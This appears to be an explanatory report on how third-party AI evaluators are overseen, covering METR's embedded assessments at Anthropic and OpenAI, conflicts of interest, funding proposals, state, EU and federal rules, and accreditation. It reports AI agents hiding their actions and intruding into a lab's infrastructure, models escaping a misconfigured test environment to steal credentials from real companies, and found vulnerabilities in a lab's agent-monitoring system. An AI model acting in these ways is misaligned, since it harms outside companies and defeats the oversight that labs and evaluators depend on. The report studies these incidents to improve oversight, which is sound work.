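Labs also control the timing of reviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer that decides case by case when to invite a review may do so when it expects a good result. Labs set the deadline for pre-release reviews too. SecureBio, for example, had four days to review Astra.

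Labs have reasons to be cautious about what they share with evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Lawyers also worry that if a lab shares board minutes or incident reports with an outsider, a court may be able to demand them.

### METR at Anthropic

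Embedded assessments could ease some of these problems, since the evaluator works inside the lab and sensitive material need not leave it. METR carried out the first one in early 2026, when staff member David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

METR (2026) reported that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. Rein found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day.

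Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. The public got a short post in March, which said that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had published a review of Anthropic's report two weeks earlier, so it was partly checking whether its own work was still sound.

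The fuller findings, published in May, were less reassuring. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but thought it was much less likely to catch any given attack. He also suspected that 5 to 20 basic vulnerabilities remained. These findings are consistent with the March post, but for two months the public had only that milder account.

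The pilot assessment was a one-off that covered a subset of Anthropic's systems. METR described no formal procedure for taking a serious finding to the board or anyone else if Anthropic declined to act. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the findings, so the pilot did not test what happens when a lab refuses.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was contracting with METR. METR's website now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit in late July, then invited them back twice in August, for six days in all.

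The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the period under study, June 26 to July 13. The investigators had seven questions to answer, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and worked together, and whether they hid their actions.

The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. The public therefore got an outside account of what the models did, but not of whether OpenAI had been careless.

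The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure either, so they had to request data from the company. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300.

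That episode is decent evidence that evaluators have some power of their own. METR had no legal right to the extra transcripts, but it could tell the public that it lacked them. A lab that brings in outsiders to restore trust does not want their report to emphasize missing data.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the scope and terms of the engagement. METR quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning in its private report. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated at the top of the public version that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

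OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and METR changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, METR acknowledged being "consciously aware" that the investigation might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. That awareness affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions.

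METR took no payment for the work, but concern about future access still influenced how it wrote the report. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, though readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher otherwise. This is the best-documented case of the pressure that critics describe.

METR and Redwood went back to OpenAI for a three-week test of its internal monitoring, which METR reported in October. Two people took part and found several new vulnerabilities.

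### The September promises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. They would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support for the idea.

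A continuous presence would fix the biggest weakness of the two pilots, which is that a lab's systems may change soon after the evaluators leave. But it could also make the evaluators less independent, because people who share an office for a year tend to become colleagues. *Embedded Assessments* suggests that staff who don't work at the lab should periodically review the embedded team's findings. Having evaluators use company laptops helps protect the lab's confidential information, but it could also give the lab control over their notes.

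The publication terms matter as much as the desks. They have varied considerably, even for the same evaluator.

| Work or proposal | What the lab can control |
|---|---|
| METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each approved which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
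| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms |
| Amodei's proposal, September 2026 | Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential third-party information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at four companies and gave each company a private report. None of the companies could change METR's conclusions. But a company can make an unwelcome conclusion easier to dismiss by withholding the evidence for it, and METR did not mark every place where it had removed supporting context.

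Amodei's terms are the narrowest of the four, but "commercially sensitive" could cover a lot. News that a lab's monitoring doesn't work would be bad for business, and someone has to decide whether Anthropic is redacting it for that reason or because it is unfavourable. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that the evaluator keep editorial control and say whether any redaction is material to the conclusions.

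Press reports soon described tensions over publication, which Kalkar and colleagues see as a threat to the independence of the new arrangements.

One possible compromise is an exit clause, which lets the lab block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a nervous lab to take part, but it would also let the lab withhold the worst reports, and an outsider who saw only the dates might assume the lab had passed.

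### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' group behind the AEF-1 standard, has endorsed embedded assessments on certain conditions. As *Embedded Assessments* summarises them, evaluators should keep full editorial control and should disclose and manage their conflicts of interest. They should also avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and any payment or other reward that depends on the outcome.

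By this standard the Hugging Face investigation is a borderline case, because METR wrote the report but OpenAI had broad powers to redact it. The rule on payment is the easiest to follow, and Apollo had already adopted it. "Significant commercial ties" is harder to apply, because a $500,000 fee would matter far more to a small evaluator with two clients than to Accenture.

Apollo recuses individual employees who have a conflict of interest, so someone who still owns shares in OpenAI can work on other companies' models. Recusal cannot help when the whole organisation has the conflict, as METR would if it reviewed UK AISI.

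*Embedded Assessments* proposes that evaluators see whatever the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, and that the lab give the evaluator a specific reason if it refuses a request. METR's investigators at OpenAI had less access than this, since they couldn't directly access infrastructure data.

### Are AI evaluators like the credit rating agencies?

Critics of client-paid evaluation often point to the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. Kalkar and colleagues write that if one agency would not give a top AAA rating, the bank could go to another that would. The government had designated the agencies, but they still gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

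A lab can distort the published results by choosing which evaluation to release, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is so close to a danger threshold that any competent evaluator is equally likely to put it above or below. A lab that hires one evaluator has a 50% chance of a favourable result. If it hires three independent evaluators and publishes only the most favourable result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

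AI evaluation resembles credit rating in several respects. A lab, like a bank, chooses who examines its product and knows more about it than the examiner does. Most people who rely on the result cannot check it. A fee-charging evaluator with few possible clients has at least as much reason to please them as a rating agency had.

But a lab cannot shop around for a lenient evaluator when only one evaluator is available. For Astra's hacking tests, OpenAI could not easily have found a more lenient evaluator of the same standing as Irregular. This is an accidental advantage of concentration. New evaluators would reduce the labs' dependence on Irregular, but they would also make it easier to shop around unless labs had to disclose every evaluation they commissioned.

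The two kinds of client also want different things. A bank always preferred a higher rating, because it made a security easier to sell. A lab has mixed feelings about a high hacking score, because it shows customers how capable the model is but may also require expensive safeguards. A lab also has less need to corrupt the evaluator than a bank had, because it can leave the evaluator out and still sell its model.

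METR and UK AISI do not fit the comparison well, since neither charges the labs. The labs give them access instead of a fee, and the footnote in METR's OpenAI report shows that access can influence them too.

A lenient evaluator might also go unnoticed for longer than the rating agencies did. Mortgages default in large numbers when ratings are too generous, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may never be used by anyone who wants to make one. There seems to be no known case of an evaluator softening a result for a paying lab, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders can see so little of the work.

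Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, prefer a different warning from finance, the Enron scandal. Arthur Andersen audited Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. An evaluator that advised a lab on its safeguards for a fee and then judged those safeguards would have a similar conflict of interest.

### Shared circles and the charge of bias

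Staff also move between evaluators and AI companies. The ControlAI adviser points out in the essay that METR's chief executive previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, that UK AISI's chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team, and that two of Apollo's founders left for Goodfire, an AI company. The adviser worries that evaluators with the same background as lab staff will look for the same dangers and hesitate to criticise friends or possible future employers, but does not object to any one of these careers.

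A commenter replied that financial regulators have the same revolving door, because few people outside banking understand it well enough to regulate it. The commenter argued that critics should therefore point to particular bad decisions rather than personal connections. That is reasonable, but outsiders have few decisions to examine when evaluators cannot discuss most of what they see.

Banking supervision, auditing and nuclear regulation limit how close examiners get to the companies they examine by rotating staff or requiring a cooling-off period before an examiner can join one of those companies. *Embedded Assessments* recommends considering both but warns that AI evaluation has few qualified people to rotate. An evaluator and a lab can come to know each other well through repeated work. METR's list of posts includes at least seven pieces of work on Anthropic published between October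 2025 and November 2026, five of them reviews of the company's risk reports.

US officials have accused evaluators of a different bias. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that members of the Trump administration distrusted many evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters favour slowing AI development because they fear it could cause human extinction. David Sacks dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

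The administration has since softened its position. The September accord that President Trump signed with technology executives endorses outside auditors but has no legal force. Some of the likely evaluators had already met with CAISI.

Some critics think evaluators are too close to the labs, while others think they are too close to the labs' opponents. Both could be partly right, since many people in AI safety have worked at labs and also worry about extinction. The charge of ideological bias is easier to test, because an evaluator that wanted to frighten people would avoid publishing reassuring results.

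METR's *Progress Report* (2026) tells its donors that AI agents inside the four companies could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation from an active investigation. It also warns that agents could plausibly start a small one, and that more robust ones would become much more plausible within months. Reporting both reassuring and worrying findings doesn't look like propaganda, but METR could still be biased in which dangers it chooses to study.

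### Do evaluations make dangerous development look respectable?

The ControlAI adviser's essay goes further and argues that evaluations do harm even when they are accurate. Since experts disagree about whether advanced AI could kill everyone, the adviser thinks companies should have to prove their research safe before continuing. Evaluators instead let the companies continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Their involvement makes the companies look responsible, although UK AISI says it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

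The author adds that evaluations make sense only if a law stops companies from releasing dangerous models, that no such law exists, and that evaluators draw money and talent away from campaigning for one. As far as the author knows, no outside evaluation has forced a company to delay or restrict a model.

Commenters objected that AI laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped get some of them passed. One argued that legislators find it easier to require evaluations when organisations able to do them already exist. Another compared the situation to US drug regulation, where companies did not have to prove their products safe and effective until 1962, after a disaster had caused public outcry and earlier laws had prepared the ground.

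The essay is mostly right about force, but it understates what voluntary testing has achieved. UK AISI and CAISI found problems that developers fixed before release, and Anthropic fixed weaknesses that Rein found. These results help if development will continue anyway. Someone who thinks development should stop could accept all of them and still conclude that evaluators make stopping less likely, and there is little evidence on whether they do.

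### Would a common fund help?

If the main problem is that labs choose and pay their evaluators, a shared fund could do both instead. Koivula and Tlaie propose one that would also rotate evaluators after a set period. AI companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, that share came to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, about as much as a large listed company pays its financial auditors.

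That amount is substantial for this field, but not overwhelming. METR's $71 million in new commitments is more than the largest company would have paid in a year, although METR may receive it over several years.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, provide the initial money for a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would depend on companies continuing to pay. If four labs contributed equally and one withdrew after a bad report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income. That is better than one evaluator losing its main client, but the cut might affect every evaluator the fund supports.

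Kalkar and colleagues would require the payments by law. They cite the fees US public companies pay towards the oversight of their auditors, and the fees drug companies have paid since 1992 for government reviews. They contrast these fees with the funding of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on removing posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust.

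In their design, an administrator would invite evaluators to submit a plan for each job. A committee would check whether each plan was technically sound and secure before comparing prices. The lab could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but could not choose the replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, which neither the labs nor the original evaluator could veto.

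This would remove most of the incentive to please a client. The authors' organisations work on AI evaluation and could benefit from such a fund, but the argument doesn't depend on who receives the money.

It would also make every evaluator dependent on the administrator. An administrator that preferred one firm could send it every lab's work, making the field more concentrated than it is now. A government that regarded evaluators as ideologues could appoint people who would exclude METR. A slow administrator could still be comparing bids when a model was due for release. To limit these risks, Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms and recusal rules for the committee, a public body to approve the budget, and an annual audit.

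Even so, sharing an administrator is probably safer than sharing a test environment. If the administrator chose badly, labs would get worse evaluations, but it would hold no models that could escape and no test tasks that hackers could steal. Its choices would also be easier to review than a private contract between a lab and an evaluator.

However, a fund could not give evaluators access to labs' systems. Unless the law also required labs to provide it, a lab could pay its share and then limit the evaluator to four days of access over a slow connection. The administrator could also assign only existing evaluators, so for hacking tests it might have to choose Irregular every time until its grants to new entrants had produced a competitor.

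## What oversight of evaluators exists?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to test a frontier model. An evaluator needs the lab's permission, but otherwise mostly follows its own standards or its customer's.

Most of the new rules that mention evaluators apply to the labs that use them, requiring a lab to hire an outside evaluator or to explain how it uses outside evaluators. Fewer rules apply to the evaluators themselves. California's are the most detailed, but they will not fully apply until 2028 or 2029.

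| Rule | Aimed at | Who must comply | From when | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Audits from January 1, 2028 | State attorney general |
| California SB 53 | Developers | Frontier developers | January 1, 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers | Frontier developers | January 1, 2027 | State attorney general |
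| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Developers | Developers that signed the Code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office |
| White House Accord | Developers | Six companies, voluntarily | First deadline December 31, 2026 | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Evaluators | Auditors that want a state designation | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Government Operations Agency |
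| California AB 1405 | Evaluators | Anyone who audits compliance with state law | January 1, 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Evaluators | Up to five verifiers in a pilot | Passed in May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposal) | Both | Very large developers and licensed verifiers | Not law | Department of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act (draft proposal) | Both | Frontier developers and licensed verifiers | Not law | Mainly CAISI |

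The rules also differ in which of an evaluator's possible failings they address.

| Rule | Competence | Independence | Security of test environments | Incident disclosure | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Labs may impose security rules on the auditor | By labs only | No |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Yes | Yes | Information security only | By labs only, elsewhere in the Code | Excuses labs that cannot find an evaluator |
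| White House Accord | No | Required but undefined | No | No | No |
| California SB 813 | Yes | Yes | Security lapses can count towards suspension | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | Yes | Yes, in detail | No | The public can report misconduct | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Expert-led bodies | Independent bodies | Not in the official summary | Not in the official summary | Caps the pilot at five |

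### Laws that make labs use outsiders

Illinois has the strongest requirement. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the state senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0. The governor signed it in July. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exceed the revenue threshold.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a lab's auditor to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published, but the lab may make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking.

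But the state has little power over an auditor that does careless work. The act doesn't provide for inspecting, fining or suspending the auditor, and its penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers. The state could perhaps fine the lab by arguing that it never had a proper audit.

The state will also see less than the auditor does, because the lab removes trade secrets and security-sensitive details before it publishes the report and sends the state a copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain them sometimes.

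The auditor checks whether the lab has followed the act's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which labs explain how they manage catastrophic risks. If a lab promises in its framework to have an outsider test each major model for hacking, the auditor can check that it did. A faulty test environment would not break the lab's commitments unless the framework also included a promise about containment. The auditor must also assess the lab's internal controls in detail, and the act mentions contractors in that context. A good auditor might therefore ask how the lab checks a firm like Irregular, but the act does not specifically require this.

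Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires audits or places a duty on evaluators. As Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, both laws make developers describe how they use third parties, so developers largely write their own commitments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes Anthropic's promise of external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's promise to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A lab that skipped outside testing could usually argue that it had kept such a commitment.

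People harmed by a faulty test could not sue under the Illinois or New York laws either, because both expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They could still try suing under other laws.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risks. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the systemic risk being tested, experience of testing models, suitable information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. The developer itself applies these criteria when it chooses an evaluator.

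The appendix lets a lab skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the lab searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. The lab must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

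The second exception is reasonable because a rule cannot create expert evaluators by itself. But the exception weakens the requirement most where evaluators are scarcest. If Irregular closed and nobody could replace it, a lab could comply with the Code without any outside hacking test.

### Rules for the evaluators themselves

Two California bills about evaluators became law on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation that auditors can apply for. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the company being assessed. It must also write suspension procedures that take "lapses in cybersecurity" into account. This seems to be the closest that any enacted US law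 on evaluators comes to covering the security of a test environment.

Existing evaluators may have trouble meeting the independence criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. It will have to decide whether METR's free use of labs' models counts as dependence, and whether the access to unreleased models that every evaluator needs does too.

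SB 813 does not require auditors to apply for designation or developers to hire a designated auditor. A designated IVO must report every year on its methods, governance and funding, but does not have to report accidents. Developers may benefit in court, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified by the state is relevant, though not conclusive.

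AB 1405 is compulsory but covers a narrower kind of work. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of controls, processes or systems necessary for complying with state law. Auditors cannot audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. They cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. They must disclose what they could not assess and keep their evidence for at least ten years.

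An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars this only during the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and start working at the lab days later.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct. The agency may investigate and may remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants answer to the state's accountancy board instead. The law protects an auditor's employees who report violations.

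Neither California law clearly covers Irregular's main business. A hacking test measures what a model can do, while a covered audit checks whether a company's controls meet state law. SB 813 uses the same definition of an audit, so it is unclear whether a firm that only tests models could apply. But under SB 813, an IVO does not have to audit compliance with state law to register. The agency may need to settle this when it writes the criteria.

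Connecticut's pilot covers AI systems more generally. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five verifiers, and the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) has required an outside evaluation of the pilot. Kalkar and colleagues write that the verifiers assess AI systems against state standards, and that companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a good reason to take part, but one verifier's faulty test could help several of them in court before anyone notices the fault.

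Other states have done less. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful. Ohio legislators have proposed a voluntary licence for verifiers that the state could revoke if their methods became obsolete. That condition would suit AI evaluation well, because tests quickly become outdated as models improve.

### Two federal proposals

Congress has passed neither of the main federal proposals. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs that carry out these assessments. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, also provides for audits twice a year, with CAISI as the main licensing body. It would override some state AI laws.

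The Great American AI Act draft would also give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This is defensible because a model could cause far more damage than METR or Apollo Research could pay for. If every victim could sue the evaluator, small organisations might refuse the work and leave it to firms with large legal departments.

But immunity would remove one of the few pressures on verifiers to be careful. An unnoticed internet connection is a mistake, not willful misconduct. If the immunity covered hacking tests, a business attacked during one might be unable to recover anything from the verifier. An insurer that had paid claims because of a faulty assessment might also be unable to recover its money. If Congress removes the threat of lawsuits, it should probably add another pressure, such as inspections.

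According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress would allow the government to act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would have great influence under such a law, because one that wrongly cleared a model would leave the government unable to intervene.

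### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. National Law Review describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls, and an internal team checks whether they work. An external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board oversees the response to both sets of findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and no agency supervises it.

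The signatories agreed that by December 31, 2026, each company would hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a process for putting its controls in place, Reuters reported. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

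The order of these deadlines is odd. The companies must hire auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditors will check. The board committees may meet before any auditor has written a report.

The first deadline should be easy to meet because the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor. Anthropic already works with Accenture, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Either company might be able to meet the deadline with these existing arrangements. National Law Review lists other gaps in the accord, including test methods, standards of independence and publication of the results. The accord also does not provide for anyone to check the auditor.

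The auditor's job is unclear. Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls and monitoring work. The White House's December statement describes hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. An accounting firm could do much of the work of assessing controls but would need a lot of help to test models.

The government has also worked on its own framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. An evaluator outside that group cannot check whether its tests match the government's, and other experts cannot review the framework for mistakes.

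Desai (2026), chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, calls the lack of minimum qualifications for assessors a critical gap. Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

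Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so if labs had to use accredited firms, it would probably gain business and METR and Apollo might lose some. This is reason for caution about Desai's remedy, but the criticism is sound, and National Law Review identified much the same gap. Desai also acknowledges that auditors and technical evaluators have different skills, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess everything.

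### What accreditation would check

An accreditation body checks whether a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. The two relevant international standards cover very different work.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI. An accreditation body that uses it checks whether the certifier has suitable auditors, manages conflicts of interest and spends enough time on each audit. The body does not check whether the certifier can measure a model's hacking ability, because ISO 42001 certification does not involve such measurements.

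ISO/IEC 17025 is a standard for testing and calibration laboratories, such as those that analyse drinking water. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent, its methods are valid, and its equipment and working conditions are suitable. It must also keep records that would allow someone to repeat a test. Accreditation covers particular kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited to test water may not be accredited to test soil.

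The 17025 standard also requires a laboratory to act when it discovers that a test did not follow the laboratory's procedures or the requirements agreed with the customer. It must consider the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, notify the customer and recall the work. This is similar to the retrospective right proposed for AI testing contracts, but it would apply to all of an accredited laboratory's customers without each having to negotiate it.

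No evaluator named in the September 2026 system cards seems to have announced 17025 accreditation for its tests of frontier models. The standard would be awkward to apply to them because assessors need a reasonably stable method to examine, and Irregular keeps changing its tasks as models improve. The standard also focuses on whether results are valid. There was little reason for it to address containment because, unlike AI models, conventional test samples such as water cannot attack other people's computers during a test.

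Proficiency testing would be easier to borrow. Several laboratories examine the same sample, and an organiser compares their answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar tests for individual AI evaluators, citing forensic laboratories. An organiser could, for example, give several evaluators a model with a known hidden behaviour and see which found it. If they all missed it, they would probably share a weakness.

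Evaluators have no agreed security standard either. The defence think tank RUSI ran workshops on the problem with labs, evaluators and security specialists, and Google supported the project. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) concluded that the risks were "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". Its framework covers seven kinds of risk, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. It assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

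Most of the seven concern what people might do to a model or steal from its developer. None is clearly about a model attacking outsiders from an evaluator's machines. This had already happened in Irregular's tests when RUSI published the framework in May 2026, but nobody had noticed.

### Would any rule have caught the Irregular fault?

When the models broke into real companies, no rule in force clearly required anyone to inspect Irregular's test environments, and probably none required public disclosure.

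The state laws require reports only of very serious incidents. Illinois lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Stealing credentials from a few companies during a misconfigured test probably fits none of these.

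The Illinois act was not yet in force. California's SB 53 was, but DLA Piper describes the two laws as very similar apart from the audits. The Illinois act requires developers, but not evaluators, to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred.

The Illinois act may have another gap. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. Developers must send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from "internal use", but the act does not define that term. A dangerous model running on an evaluator's machines might therefore count as neither deployed nor in internal use.

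The EU Code is a better candidate because its signatories agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office, within five days if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign the Code. Lawyers could dispute whether these break-ins were serious enough and whether the commitment covered unreleased models. Even if the commitment applied, the labs would have reported to the regulator, not the public.

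Ordinary data-breach laws are unlikely to solve the problem, because they mostly require the organisation that held the data to notify people. In this case, that would have been the companies the models attacked, and two of the first three had not noticed anything.

The rules that take effect later would help only a little. An Illinois auditor might ask how a lab supervises its evaluators, but would visit only once a year and focus on the framework. California could suspend Irregular's designation if Irregular had one, but the agency would first have to learn of the fault. AB 1405 would probably not apply, because Irregular was not auditing compliance with state law.

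Although the accord has no legal force, it is relevant because it specifically mentions models gaining access to technical systems in unintended ways. A thorough auditor working under it could have asked Anthropic who verified the network settings in outside tests. In early 2026, nobody did so reliably. But the auditor would have had to think of the question, and Anthropic would not have had to publish the answer.

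Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 would probably have required Irregular to tell affected customers about the fault, which it did anyway within days of learning of it. Accreditation would have helped more beforehand, if an assessor had made Irregular record and verify its test conditions. Irregular could still have made mistakes after passing an assessment.

### How finance handles shared suppliers

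Public companies rely on a few large audit firms, and banks rely on a few large technology suppliers. Regulators inspect both kinds of supplier, but for different reasons.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron scandal. Firms that audit US public companies must register with it. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, examine the working papers and review the firm's quality control system. The board can fine a firm or revoke its registration.

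An equivalent body for AI could choose a sample of Irregular's test runs and compare the planned and actual network settings, without repeating the tests. One inspection could protect all of Irregular's customers, and inspectors who visited several evaluators might notice a weakness common to all of them.

Inspections have not made auditing less concentrated. Four firms still dominate the audits of large public companies, down from five before Arthur Andersen collapsed. The PCAOB has also had problems with independence. In 2019 the US securities regulator fined KPMG $50 million, partly because it had used leaked information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the leaks involved people who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG.

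This problem could be worse in AI. Kalkar and colleagues report that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with lab staff and the evaluators that labs hire. An inspectorate would probably have to recruit from the same pool.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals with dependence more directly. Banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. They must also consider whether they rely too much on one supplier and, if a service supports an important function, plan how they could leave. European supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that would be hard to replace and whose failure would affect many financial firms. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Accenture.

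Supervisors can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect its premises, recommend changes, and fine it for refusing to cooperate. As a last resort, national authorities can order a bank to suspend or end its use of the supplier.

With a similar register of AI evaluators, a supervisor would have known in early 2026 that at least four labs were using Irregular for hacking tests. The supervisor would not have known about the open connection, but it would have had good reason to inspect Irregular before inspecting a firm with one client. Once Anthropic found the fault, the supervisor could also have used the register to identify which labs to contact. In reality, the public did not learn about Google's case until September.

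DORA's last resort, ordering a firm to stop using a supplier, would work badly for evaluators. A bank can move to another cloud provider, though it may take years, but a lab ordered to stop using Irregular might release its next model without an outside hacking test. DORA also requires the financial firm, not its supplier, to report major incidents, so a version for AI would need an extra rule requiring the evaluator to notify all its customers.

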